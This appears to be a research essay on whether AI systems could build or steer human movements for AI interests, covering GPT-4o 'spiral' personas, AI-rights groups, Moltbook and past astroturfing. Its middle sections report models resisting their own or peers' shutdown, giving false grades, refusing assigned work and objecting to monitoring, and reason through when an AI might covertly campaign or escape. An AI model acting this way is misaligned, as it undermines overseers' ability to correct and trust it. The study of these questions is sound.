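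She arranged the cases into a typical sequence. In April, users reported that their chatbot had "awakened". In May, they introduced the persona on Reddit, usually with a long manifesto that the chatbot had written, and began to describe themselves and the persona as a pair. By June, the pair had a project. In July, many users let the chatbot write almost everything they posted, and personas held long conversations with one another through their users' accounts. In August, activity declined. Some users had already lost faith, most often because the chatbot told a lie too blatant to believe, and others drifted back to their old interests after OpenAI removed GPT-4o.

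Some users circulated prompts that would bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots, or saved descriptions of a persona so that it could continue elsewhere. Others set up forums and websites for a loose creed that Lopez calls Spiralism, or wrote texts that they hoped would end up in the training data of future models.

Some users began advocating for AI rights, and they asked for much the same rights each time. Lopez was most comfortable with these projects. She found them mostly honest and thought they usually matched a value the user already held.

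Lopez's evidence has serious limits. She looked through "hundreds if not thousands" of accounts by hand but gives no count of cases, so we can't tell how common each stage was. She found the accounts by looking for a distinctive style, which makes it less surprising that they resemble one another. Her sample also leaves out people who had similar conversations but never posted about them. She lists heavy drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but she had no comparison group, so these are only impressions. The cases were also less orderly than her monthly sequence suggests. She warns that the timing varied a lot and that she ordered some phases for the sake of the story.

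Even the sudden start in April has more than one possible cause. Lopez suspects an update to GPT-4o on 27 March. But in the same month the model began generating images, which became a craze, and Altman said that ChatGPT had added a million users in an hour. Some of the boom may reflect this growth in users.

### Four ways to read the spiral cases

A commenter on Lopez's essay thought she had left out the obvious explanation, that these people believed what their chatbots told them. Anyone who thought a sentient being was trapped and in distress might well post strange texts on Reddit to help it. The commenter compared her approach to an account of Christianity that treats the Bible as an infectious text and never mentions what Christians believe. On this reading, the users were altruists who may have been mistaken about the facts.

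Lopez largely agreed that altruism and curiosity motivated them. She added that many also enjoyed feeling important, which the chatbot had encouraged. This hardly affects whether they were sincere supporters, since many people in human movements enjoy feeling important too.

Some of it may have been role-play. Lopez found the personas' plans for a successor to civilisation very silly and considered calling them role-play, but hesitated because the texts seemed so earnest. A reader can't easily tell a believer from someone enjoying a shared fiction. What people give up for it is better evidence. Many of these users had stopped posting about any of their earlier subjects, which suggests that it was more than a game, at least for them.

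Sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with and flatter their users, also explains a good deal. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the updated model praised almost anything, including plainly dangerous decisions. Lopez noticed that a few personas opposed Spiralism, apparently because their users did.

Sycophancy is a weaker explanation for why so many people with different interests ended up with spirals. Lopez takes this convergence as a possible sign of what the AI systems want. But the users were mostly talking to the same model, and a model can repeat the same verbal habits across many conversations without wanting anything.

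The explanation Lopez finds most likely doesn't require a plan either. Some personas led their users to post things that produced more such personas, so those personas spread, much as chain letters do. She still lists a deliberate attempt to lay the groundwork for a takeover as a possibility.

Full transcripts could help decide between these readings because they would show whether the user or the chatbot first proposed a project, but Lopez found only a few. She infers that the personas often took the lead, since most of the users had not seemed the type to start a crusade. Her inference is reasonable, but it relies on old Reddit posts.

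Whatever the cause, the preaching mostly failed. *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026) summarises reporting by The Verge that many of the accounts drew little or no engagement. Some users had forums as well as their chatbots, but many seem to have had hardly any human audience.

### Organisations for AI rights

The United Foundation for AI Rights (UFAIR) has a more conventional form. Michael Samadi, a Texas businessman, founded it in December 2024 after long conversations with ChatGPT, according to *Debate About AI Rights and Welfare Includes Concerns About Mental Health Risks* (Crouse, 2025). UFAIR names his chatbot persona, Maya, as a co-founder. Futurism's *Everybody Hurts* reported that in 2025 UFAIR claimed to consist of three humans and seven AIs and to have formed at the AIs' request.

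The Guardian took a different view of Maya, describing its conversation as a mirror of ideas and language from months of chats. The two accounts may not conflict much, because a chatbot that follows its user's lead could quite easily propose an organisation to address how people treat AI after months of talking about it.

UFAIR collects conversations with chatbots as evidence and opposes shutting down programs that show a personality, according to *Pazzi per l'Intelligenza artificiale* (Vinciguerra, 2026). It also publishes essays, many of them written partly or wholly by Maya. Its size is less clear. In an October press release, UFAIR (2025) claimed that its work spanned more than 15 countries, but the only firm number it has given is three human members. Stanford CodeX's legal technology directory entry, *United Foundation for AI Rights*, lists it as an active nonprofit in Houston and gives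 no figure for its funding.

Cyan Society, a registered nonprofit in Sacramento, California, also campaigns for AI personhood. It argues that legal recognition would speed up science and help keep AI systems aligned with human aims, so its case doesn't depend on any particular chatbot's plea.

Individuals sometimes act alone, as in the request that the law firm Cripps describes in *We were asked to represent a sentient AI*. Cripps points out that long conversations can lead people to see a personality where there is none. By Tilly's and Diani's definitions, a handful of small organisations and isolated clients is not yet a movement. They would have to connect with one another and with a wider public.

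### How many people might sympathise?

That wider public may be larger than the organisations suggest. The Sentience Institute, an American research group, runs the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey on samples chosen to represent US adults. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 2021 and 2023. In 2023, about one in five adults believed some AI systems were already sentient, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI.

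The 38% supported rights for sentient AI systems, and most respondents did not think any existed, so the figure does not measure support for the rights of existing systems. If belief in present sentience and support for rights were unrelated, about 8% of adults would hold both views. The two are probably related, so the true share is likely higher, but it can't exceed the one in five who believed in present sentience. Perhaps one adult in ten, then, would have been inclined to sympathise with a campaign for the rights of existing systems.

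The survey also found potential opponents, as 69% of respondents in 2023 supported a ban on sentient AI. Some of them may also have favoured rights, since a person can think that a sentient machine would deserve protection and that nobody should build one. A campaign for more such systems would lose those people's support.

These answers predate GPT-4o, so opinion may have changed since. In the #Keep4o campaign's own survey of 604 people, 75% said the model had increased their connections with other people. That survey is evidence mainly about committed users of GPT-4o.

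### Did an AI system direct any of it?

None of these cases is a clear example of an AI orchestrator building a movement. The closest is probably somewhere among the spiral personas.

| Example | Closest case | Who directed it |
|---|---|---|
| #Keep4o | Prompted | Users |
| Spiral personas | Prompted, with some possibly orchestrated | Unclear, though chatbots wrote many of the posts |
| UFAIR | Prompted | Samadi, although UFAIR credits the AIs with the idea |
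| Cyan Society | Unprompted, as far as its own description shows | People |

#Keep4o comes nearest to a real movement. Its supporters were sincere, they formed ties through a coalition and a vigil, and they pressed their claims in public on a company that could grant them. They also carried on for months without the model in ChatGPT, although this is weaker evidence than usual because its absence was their grievance. What they mostly wanted was something for themselves.

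Lopez wonders whether GPT-4o's return in August 2025 was more than luck. She credits the model with inspiring the campaign, and expects future models to learn from the record that such campaigns can work. But nobody has produced evidence that GPT-4o planned the protest or coordinated its users. Lai's sample included automated accounts, though, so software may have written some of the early posts. By February 2026 the model may even have been working against the campaign. The organisers alleged that OpenAI had instructed GPT-4o to present the move to a newer model as positive, safe and beneficial.

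Posting linked to the spiral personas fell after OpenAI removed GPT-4o, and many users returned to their earlier interests, as one would expect if the activity had depended mostly on the chatbot. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI restored the model within days for paying users, the decline had partly begun before the removal, and Lopez still found new cases afterwards.

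## Would AI agents have reason to organise, and do they organise among themselves?

Nobody has shown that GPT-4o planned the campaign to bring it back, but a more capable system might have a motive to start one. Since January 2026, researchers have been able to observe how AI agents interact on a social network meant only for them.

### Why an AI system might want human allies

Suppose an AI system wants something that its developer does not, such as more computing power for a project of its own. The developer owns the system and can retrain it or switch it off, and either would probably end the project. If the system can't take control by force, it could try to escape to other computers or persuade people to give it more freedom. It might first ask for permission to do one particular thing, and later for legal rights. Only people can change the law, so it would need human allies.

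Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* describes a prisoner's dilemma between people and AI systems whose goals conflict with people's, that can reason strategically and that are at least moderately powerful. If a system's goals overlap 40% with its developer's, the developer would gain by replacing it with one whose goals overlap 80%. The system expects this and has reason to resist, which gives the developer more reason to act quickly. Whatever its opponent does, each side does best by disabling the other, although both would be better off at peace.

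Salib and Goldstein's remedy is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can. People and AI systems could then trade, and the prospect of future trades would give each side a reason to keep the other around. They don't think a right against being switched off would work on its own. People couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI systems grew more capable, and it would take from people whatever it gave to AI systems. Yet the AI-rights group UFAIR campaigns for something close to that right.

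Salib and Goldstein propose a change in the law but don't predict that AI systems will campaign for it. An AI system with its own goals might well decide not to, because demanding freedom would reveal that its goals differ from its developer's, and the developer could respond by retraining it. Campaigning in secret would only delay that response until someone discovered the campaign. For many systems, the safer course might be to do the assigned work and wait.

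If a system did campaign, one concession might not satisfy it. For example, a system that wanted computing power could use a right to own property to get more, and would then have a reason to oppose any law that still limited how much it could get.

### Would AI systems have lasting goals, common interests and patience?

Salib and Goldstein concede that systems such as GPT-4o were "not very goal-oriented", though they attribute this to technical limits that developers are working to overcome. Agents can now work on a task for days, but a person usually chooses the task. To build a movement for its own interests, an agent would need a goal that persisted through the end of the task, new instructions and perhaps retraining.

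It is also unclear whose survival an AI system would be fighting for. A popular model runs as thousands of copies at once, and one copy's conversation can end while the rest carry on. Copies of one model may want similar things because they share weights. Models from different developers have less in common and may even be rivals, because a computer running an old model can't also run a new one. It is hard to see what GPT-5 would have gained from the campaign to preserve GPT-4o.

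Patience matters because movements are slow. Suppose peaceful trade brings an AI system 3 units a year of whatever it wants, while turning on its trading partners would bring 10 units at once and nothing afterwards. If the system has a 90% chance each year of surviving to trade again, it can expect 3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 30 units from peace, so it should keep trading. If the chance is only 50%, it can expect 6 units, so it should take the 10.

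These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to a movement, which may take years of effort before it wins anything. OpenAI kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about 21 months. A system that expected to be available for about that long would have little reason to start a movement unless it also cared about its successors.

### What models say about their own interests

Some models express preferences about shutdown, and a fairly small amount of training can produce them. *Consciousness Cluster* describes an experiment with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that normally denies being conscious. Researchers trained it on 600 examples in which it claimed to be conscious and to have feelings while still identifying as an AI. They tested it for 20 preferences that were not in the examples. After the training, the model sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down. It also objected to people monitoring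 its reasoning, asked for lasting memory and more autonomy, and said that AI systems deserve moral consideration.

Those answers resemble the programme of an AI-rights group, though the training examples did not contain them. The model may have drawn on human writing, in which conscious beings usually want to survive, keep some privacy and make their own choices. It may also have been playing a conscious AI. When the researchers instructed the ordinary GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious, its preferences generally shifted in the same directions and by larger amounts. If one instruction can produce a preference, another can presumably remove it, so such preferences are a poor basis for a campaign that has to last for years.

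The effects were weaker in two other models the researchers trained. However, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.0 and 4.1, which had no extra training, gave answers similar to the retrained GPT-4.1's on several preferences. Both Claude models say they are uncertain whether they are conscious.

A model's denial that it has preferences or experiences is no more reliable than its claim to have them. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) analysed 4,595 conversations with 115 models. Models that first denied having preferences later denied having experiences 52 to 63% of the time, compared with 10 to 16% for models that had engaged with the opening question about preferences. DeTure treats these denials as a product of training, and developers can apparently train a model to give either answer.

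Some preferences that AI systems state would give a movement little to demand. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kyle Fish, who works on model welfare at Anthropic, discussed the company's assessment of Claude, in which the model showed a consistent preference for helpful work and a strong aversion to harmful tasks. A system that wanted nothing else would need suitable assignments more than legal rights.

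### What models do to protect one another

The retrained GPT-4.1 acted on its new preferences only when the researchers invited it to. For example, when they asked it to contribute to a proposal for analysing models' reasoning, it sometimes openly added clauses that limited the surveillance. It still helped with tasks that it said conflicted with its preferences, and the researchers never saw it sabotage one.

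Most of their tests measured statements, though, so they may have missed some behaviour. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) studied models trained on text about autonomy and self-preservation. It also found that "cooperative" covers several behaviours that don't always occur together, such as committing to an answer and staying accurate when a user disagrees.

Experiments on whether models protect one another have had more worrying results. Researchers at two University of California campuses gave eight models jobs, such as grading another model's work, where doing the job faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown. Nobody told the models to prevent this, but *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight sometimes tried, for instance by giving false grades or interfering with the shutdown. They tried more often when the other model had a record of cooperation, in up to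 99% of trials.

Most of the models acted covertly, but Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest to advocacy. According to Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, it refused the work, called the shutdown unethical and argued that the other model deserved an appeals process. In some cases it also tried to talk the user out of the shutdown.

The researchers suggested that the models might have a general aversion to harming other agents or, as quoted in Fortune (2026), "something resembling AI solidarity". Dawn Song, who led the work, told Kahn that her team did not know the cause and had not yet tested whether models would do the same for a human employee. Later experiments with four models found no significant difference between protecting an AI system from shutdown and protecting a person from dismissal. The behaviour therefore looks more like misplaced kindness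 than loyalty to other AI systems, and a movement for AI interests would need at least some of that loyalty.

Models' efforts to protect themselves also depend heavily on the prompt. Kahn describes Google DeepMind research on earlier experiments in which models had resisted their own shutdown. The resistance almost disappeared when the prompts did not stress the importance of the assigned goal. Song said her team's prompts had contained no such language, so such language can't explain why models protected other models.

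Developers say they train models not to undermine human oversight. Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution, a document that sets out how the model should behave. It includes an instruction to be "broadly safe", which Anthropic uses to mean, above all, not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI systems. Kahn points out that the constitution also describes Anthropic's commitment to preserving retired models. This could suggest to Claude that preventing deletion is important, although the document contains no instruction to protect itself or other models. Haiku's behaviour only partly fits the training aim, because it told people what it objected to, which overseers need to know, but still refused to do the job.

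### A social network for agents

Moltbook opened in late January 2026. It works like the discussion site Reddit, except that only AI agents are supposed to post, comment and vote, while people watch. Most agents connect through OpenClaw, a program that runs on a person's computer and periodically prompts the agent to follow a checklist from Moltbook's server. Within days, agents were debating their own consciousness, posting manifestos against humanity and joining a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 122,438 early posts and found that agent identity and consciousness were among the main themes.

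In aggregate, the agents' activity looks quite human. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, followed about 185,000 active agents on Moltbook over eight months. As on human platforms, a few posts and communities attracted most of the activity, and interest in a post faded with time. A ten-hour-old post drew new comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. However, upvotes increased less with comments than they do on Reddit, where a post with ten times as many comments gets about ten times as many upvotes. On Moltbook, it got only about six times as many.

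A feed that promotes popular posts could produce many patterns like these by itself, so they don't show that the participants care about one another. The agents' reaction to spam is better evidence of shared norms. In February, posts in a fixed format for creating a cryptocurrency token flooded the site. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found 886 posts about the flood in communities devoted to other subjects, and 305 of those posts were complaints. Of the 60 communities that discussed the spam without having received any, 30 produced at least one complaint. The agents publicly stated a common grievance, but that falls well short of organising a campaign.

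The agents also rarely formed relationships. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) report in *Form Without Function* that 91.4% of the agents that posted never returned to their own threads. Only 3.3% of interactions were reciprocal, compared with 22 to 60% on human platforms, and nearly two thirds of comments had no argumentative connection to the post they answered. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) found in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* that agents hardly changed what they wrote in response to feedback or to one another. No lasting leaders emerged, and agents did not agree on which members were influential.

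The agents did not stay in character for long either. Feng and colleagues scored how closely agents' posts and comments matched the agents' descriptions of themselves. Among agents active for at least a week, the average score fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 on the seventh. The median was 0.491 for content paired with random agents' descriptions. By the end of the week, an agent's own description matched its content about as well as a random agent's did, and an agent that drifts this quickly would be an unreliable founder for a movement.

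Moltbook's instructions may explain much of this. The site's files encouraged agents to "be the friend who shows up", and Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents did whatever was on the checklist. New limits changed their behaviour at once, but they ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until it became a step on the list. The conversations may therefore have been empty because the agents had been given so little to do together. They might achieve more with a common task and a better memory.

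### Who wrote the manifestos?

People may have prompted many of the posts that made Moltbook famous. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, looked for signs of this in the timing of posts. An agent that nobody prompts should post fairly regularly, because OpenClaw wakes it on a timer. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. An agent that posts every four hours on average scores 0.25 if the standard deviation is one hour, and 1.25 if it is five hours.

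Li took scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1 as a sign of human prompting. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

Li then traced six themes that spread widely, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. The earliest posts about consciousness and Crustafarianism came from accounts that posted at irregular intervals. The first anti-human post came from an agent with an intermediate score. After a security breach closed the site for 44 hours and owners had to reconnect their agents, anti-human posts fell from 0.43% of the total to 0.06%. This drop would be expected if the posts had depended on people's efforts.

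None of this settles who wrote a given post. An agent may post irregularly because its owner's computer is unreliable. Li also gives inconsistent results for the main check on the method, reporting in one place that human-influenced agents returned first after the shutdown and in another that autonomous agents did.

But other evidence also suggests that people had a large part in it. Journalists found that the site's exposed systems let people post as any agent. Security researchers found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Even an agent that posts on its own follows a personality file, which its owner may have written to make it act like a prophet or a rebel.

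Many owners also seem to have lost interest. De Marzo and colleagues found that the number of agents active each week peaked near 124,000 during the launch, then fell to less than a tenth of that. A human movement can shrink just as fast, but its members can decide for themselves whether to stay.

### Coordination without solidarity

Agents with a common task have organised themselves much better. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) compares two incidents in 2026 in which OpenAI's agents formed groups with their own norms and, in one case, temporary leaders.

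Simon had previously studied how people communicate during disasters, and he saw many similarities with the agents. When people settle on a common hashtag in a crisis, it helps them coordinate and also expresses solidarity and a shared identity. Simon found that the agents' conventions helped them coordinate, but he found no evidence of solidarity. The groups dissolved when the agents' runs ended.

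A few episodes looked more like sacrifice. Some agents took actions likely to end their own runs so that others could learn from the result, and one described a similar act as altruistic. Tilly would have counted such behaviour by human activists as a display of commitment. Simon accepts the resemblance but cautions that neither the actions nor the words establish a motive. The investigators whose reports he used also warned that their automated analysis may have overstated how coordinated the agents were.

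Agents can therefore divide up work, agree on conventions and follow a leader, at least while they share a task. An AI orchestrator could use these abilities to pursue its own goals or those of a state or a firm. But the agents in these incidents were cooperating to complete tasks, not to make demands on behalf of AI systems.

To create a movement of people, even a lasting alliance of agents with a list of demands would have to find human supporters who believed in the cause, formed ties with one another and kept going without the agents. Moltbook attracted a worldwide human audience, and some people who watched agents discuss their own consciousness may have come to sympathise with them. But most sympathisers never take part in a movement, as the Dutch missile study showed.

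## What did astroturfing and troll farms achieve before AI agents?

Governments and companies were manufacturing public support well before AI agents could help them. Much as a hidden AI orchestrator would, they had to get strangers to act for an organiser they would never meet. The best-documented attempt is by the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg that ran a troll farm with a large budget. Its employees posed as Americans online and got real people to turn out on American streets.

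### Borrowed causes

The Russian businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin funded the Internet Research Agency. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* concluded that the agency worked at the Kremlin's direction to help Donald Trump win the presidential election and to set Americans against one another. The agency cost about $1.25 million a month to run. About 3.3 million Facebook users followed its pages, and Facebook estimated that up to 126 million people may have come across its posts.

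The special counsel Robert Mueller investigated the agency for the U.S. Department of Justice. He reported that its employees first ran fake personal accounts and then, by early 2015, pages for supposed American activist groups, such as Being Patriotic, Secured Borders, Blacktivist, LGBT United and United Muslims of America. They also ran a Twitter account on which they posed as Tennessee Republicans.

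None of these causes was new. *Russian Twitter disinformation campaigns reach across the American political spectrum* (Freelon and Lokot, 2020) found that the agency's accounts used racial and political identities to get into separate groups of real users on the left and right. Race was its most common subject, and about two thirds of its Facebook advertisements contained a term related to it.

Blacktivist's followers already believed that police violence mattered, which saved the Internet Research Agency a lot of work. It could skip what Klandermans calls consensus mobilisation, or winning people over to a cause. A campaign for AI interests would have fewer existing supporters to draw on. It might start with the #Keep4o users, but most of them wanted the chatbot back for their own use.

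### How many people came?

Thirteen of the agency's Facebook pages promoted at least 130 events. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, about 338,300 real accounts engaged with the promotions and 62,500 people said they would attend, an average of about 480 per event. Actual turnout at the dozens of rallies Mueller's investigators identified ranged from few or no people to hundreds. KUT's *Confederate rally in Houston cited in Mueller report* (2019) adds that some events never took place.

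The agency's most notorious event was a pair of opposing rallies in Houston on 21 May 2016. Heart of Texas, a page that promoted Texan secession, announced a noon protest against the "Islamization" of the state, outside the Islamic Da'wah Center. The Texas Tribune reported that United Muslims of America advertised a rally in defence of Islamic knowledge for the same place and time. The agency spent $200 promoting both.

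Heart of Texas eventually had more than 250,000 followers, but no more than a dozen people came to its protest in Houston. Many of the followers lived far from the city or joined the page later. Nobody from Heart of Texas came, which a local newspaper noticed at the time, according to Houston Press.

As many as 100 people turned up to oppose the protest, more than took part in it. *Researchers reverse-engineer 2016 Texas protest organized by Russian Internet Research Agency* (Hendrix, 2021) describes interviews in which counterprotesters, local organisers and journalists credited this turnout to activists in Houston rather than to the agency's second page. They told researchers at the University of Texas that the activists had seen the Heart of Texas announcement and used their own networks to bring people out against it.

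The agency's claims about its events were unreliable. In August 2016 it planned simultaneous rallies for Trump across Florida. It told local groups that it had volunteers in about 25 places and told a Trump campaign official that 13 locations were confirmed, according to messages quoted in a 2018 U.S. Department of Justice indictment. Its advertisements reached more than 59,000 Facebook users in Florida, and about 8,300 of them clicked. The Senate committee names actual gatherings in Fort Lauderdale and Coral Springs, and Trump's Facebook account thanked supporters in Miami. There may have been others, but probably not in all 13 places.

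The agency's largest crowd probably came on 12 November 2016, four days after the election. It promoted two rallies in New York that day, one for the president-elect and one called "Trump is NOT my President". The Hill, a Washington newspaper, later reported that thousands of people joined the second. The agency gave the protesters a time and a place but did little to motivate them, since New Yorkers had already been protesting all week.

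### Americans did the work

The agency's employees could not attend their own rallies, so they depended on Americans. They usually looked for a coordinator among the people who had shown interest in an event. From March 2016 the agency's budget included payments for "activists". It paid a Florida woman more than $1,000 to appear at two rallies dressed as Hillary Clinton in a prison uniform, and paid someone else to build a cage on a truck. Another activist received more than $1,000 in connection with several racial justice rallies. An instructor earned about $700 for teaching 12 self-defence classes in a park.

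By late August 2016 the agency was keeping a list of more than 100 Americans it had contacted, with notes on their political views and what it had asked them to do. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Grand jury indicts thirteen Russian individuals and three Russian companies*, the Americans it recruited did not know they were dealing with Russians.

The Russian news outlet RBC estimated that the agency spent about $80,000 to support 100 American activists, who organised 40 protests. That comes to about $2,000 a protest, which an AI orchestrator with modest funds could afford.

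Some of these people were presumably there for the money, but others were plainly sincere. One Houston counterprotester learned of the Russian involvement from a photograph of the event on the front page of *The New York Times*, and laughed. This person thought the event's origin hardly mattered because opposing hateful people was worthwhile anyway.

Supporters who are sincere, know one another and protest in public would meet three of the four conditions for a real movement. The supporters in Houston had met those three before the agency got involved. Their local activist networks could also have outlasted the agency, because they had never depended on it.

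### Did the posts change anyone's mind?

The best evidence on persuasion comes from Twitter. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) studied 1,496 Americans who had agreed to share their Twitter account names. A polling company surveyed them in April 2016 and again just before the election, then asked how they had voted. The researchers collected 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed and picked out those from accounts Twitter had linked to foreign governments.

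About 1% of the sample, or 15 people, accounted for 70% of the exposures to Russian accounts, and 10% accounted for 98%. Respondents who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents. Most of the material therefore went to people already likely to vote for Trump. Even in the last month of the campaign, when the agency was busiest, the average respondent's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians.

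Eady and colleagues compared each person's answers before and after the campaign. People with more Russian posts in their feeds did not change their positions on eight policy issues in any consistent way, nor did they come to see the candidates as further apart. The estimated effect on voting was a fall of 0.18 percentage points in support for Trump, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 to a rise of 0.78. The estimate is indistinguishable from zero, and a large effect looks unlikely.

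The study has several limits. Nobody assigned the posts at random, and the researchers could see what was in a person's feed but not what the person read. They relied on Twitter to identify the Russian accounts. A few people had most of the exposure, so the same posts might have affected a different audience differently. The study covers only Twitter, but the agency promoted many of its rallies on Facebook.

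The study measured opinions and votes but not whether anyone went to a rally or joined a group, which is the more important gap for a movement. The agency could have changed almost nobody's mind and still brought out people who already agreed with it. This seems to be roughly what happened at its better-attended events.

Eady and colleagues suggest that the agency may have done the most damage by convincing Americans that it had succeeded, which gave them a reason to distrust the election.

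### Fake comments

A company that wants a favourable ruling may need only the appearance of public support until officials decide, not a movement. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, received more than 22 million public comments while considering whether to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The New York attorney general investigated and found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake (Arbel, 2021).

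Broadband for America, a coalition of internet providers and trade groups, paid $4.2 million for a campaign that produced 8.5 million of the fake comments sent to the FCC, or about 49 cents per comment. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), the coalition hired firms that were supposed to attract real commenters with prizes such as gift cards. The firms instead made up the responses and signed them with the names of real consumers who had not consented.

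Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* reports that three of the firms agreed to pay $4.4 million, and that the attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud. If the companies didn't know, they had paid for the support of real people, and their suppliers invented supporters because it was easier. Contractors hired by an AI orchestrator to recruit supporters could do the same.

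Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?* attributes another 7.7 million fake comments to a 19-year-old college student. That is nearly as many as the $4.2 million campaign produced. AI agents can write more varied and convincing comments than those of 2017, but fake support was already too cheap for its price to have held movements back.

The comments may not have achieved much either. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* notes that the FCC repealed the rules despite concerns about the process. But the FCC's majority had favoured repeal before the comments arrived, so it would probably have repealed the rules anyway.

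### Paid crowds and hired organisers

Faking support at a public hearing is harder than faking it online, because people have to attend in person. In 2018 The Lens, a news site in New Orleans, revealed that actors had posed as supporters of a proposed gas power plant at city council hearings. They wore matching T-shirts, one of the signs of unity that Tilly lists. Most earned about $60, and those who spoke got $200. The electricity company, Entergy, had hired a public relations firm, which had hired a company that supplies crowds. Entergy said it had not known about the payments. The council fined Entergy $5 million but let the plant go ahead.

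Hired organisers can also mobilise people who sincerely support a cause, unlike the actors, whose support ended with the job. The sociologist Edward Walker studied these organisers in *Grassroots for Hire* (2014). Companies and advocacy groups pay consultants to find members of the public who are likely to agree with them, and to help those people write to politicians or attend meetings. The consultants tend to look for people who are already politically active, because they are the easiest to recruit. Walker found that deceptive campaigns were often ineffective.

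Such a campaign is hard to classify because the people may be sincere but might never have written without a consultant whose client stood to gain. As with people who post text from a campaign app, it matters most whether they form ties with one another and carry on after the contract ends. If they do, it matters little who first paid to bring them together.

This kind of consulting is probably the closest human precedent for an AI orchestrator. A consultant starts with a client's goal and a list of likely sympathisers, and the work is largely messaging and scheduling, which AI agents can do. The work doesn't require deception, because a consultant can tell people who the client is. An AI agent could be just as open about itself, if people were willing to work with it.

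### What happens after exposure

Experiments suggest that hidden sponsorship can sway opinion until people find out about it. In a study published in 2007, Michael Pfau and colleagues tested messages from corporate front groups, organisations that hide a company's interest behind a public-spirited name. The messages moved opinion in the sponsor's favour, but when participants learned who was behind them, the gains faded and the sponsor's reputation suffered.

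Exposed astroturfing can also harm honest groups. In *Poisoning the Well* (2023), Walker and Andrew Le reported survey experiments in which people read about advocacy groups with hidden backers. Learning of the deception reduced participants' trust in advocacy organisations generally, not only in the deceptive group. These experiments measured what people said shortly after reading about an unfamiliar group. Someone who has spent a year in a group and has friends there might react quite differently.

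This has happened at least once. In 2018, according to Hendrix, several American groups planning a protest against a white nationalist rally found that they had been working with one of the agency's operatives on the protest's Facebook event. Facebook removed the event, which made it harder for the groups to organise. Andrew Batcher, one of the organisers, complained that the removal made them look like "Russian pawns", although they had done the organising themselves.

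Batcher's group and the Houston counterprotester both kept their purpose after the exposure. Their reasons for acting did not depend on who had created an event page. Exposure should do more harm where people joined because they thought many others had, as in the threshold example, where the crowd collapsed when everyone became slightly more cautious.

A covert campaign for AI interests may therefore do the most harm to people who argue for AI welfare openly. If an AI agent had secretly run one group, critics could accuse it of controlling the others too, and sincere members would find that hard to disprove.

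### What lasted

The Internet Research Agency got plenty of attention. American news organisations quoted its fake accounts as ordinary citizens, and Donald Trump Jr. shared some of their posts. It also managed to organise one-off events, at least where people already felt strongly. But investigators do not seem to have found any organisation that the agency founded and Americans then kept going. Facebook and the other platforms removed its known accounts in 2017, and its pages disappeared with them.

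This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the agency was not trying to build anything that would last. Its main goal, according to one of its manuals, was to destabilise American political life, and an organisation that supported Muslims one month and attacked them the next could hardly have kept its members' trust. The broadband industry and Entergy each wanted only a single decision. These cases show that low-effort deception produces short-lived results, but we can learn less from them about what a patient organiser with a consistent cause could do.

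The best-known example of a long-term hidden sponsor is the CIA, which secretly funded the US National Student Association from the early 1950s until the magazine *Ramparts* exposed it in 1967. The association had real members and survived the scandal. But students had founded it in 1947, so this is another case of a sponsor using a cause it didn't create. It suggests a hidden sponsor can last much longer inside an existing organisation than behind an invented one.

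### The campaigns nobody found

The CIA's arrangement stayed secret for about 15 years, so a researcher surveying covert campaigns in 1965 would have missed it. Any survey made today can likewise miss campaigns that are still secret. The Senate committee relied largely on social media companies to identify Russian activity, and admitted that the full extent of that activity "remains unknown" to the committee, the companies and the rest of the government.

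If successful campaigns are harder to detect than failed ones, the known cases will make success look rarer than it is. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose that 20 of 200 covert attempts to start a movement succeeded. If investigators find half of the failures but only one in 20 of the successes, they will know of 90 failures and one success. They would then estimate a success rate of about 1%, when the true rate was 10%.

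A successful campaign might well be harder to detect. Once real people have taken over, the founder can stop posting, leaving an ordinary movement with an obscure beginning. Investigators also have less reason to look into a group whose members are obviously real.

But some failures go unrecorded too. A fake group that attracts nobody may never come to an investigator's attention, so the known campaigns may be more successful than the average attempt. Secrets are also hard to keep in a lasting organisation, which has members who remember how it started, finances that somebody has to explain, and people who fall out and talk to journalists. *Ramparts* got its story from a former officer of the student association. The bias is therefore more likely to hide small groups whose founder has been forgotten than a large movement that someone still secretly controls.

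## What have AI-run influence campaigns achieved?

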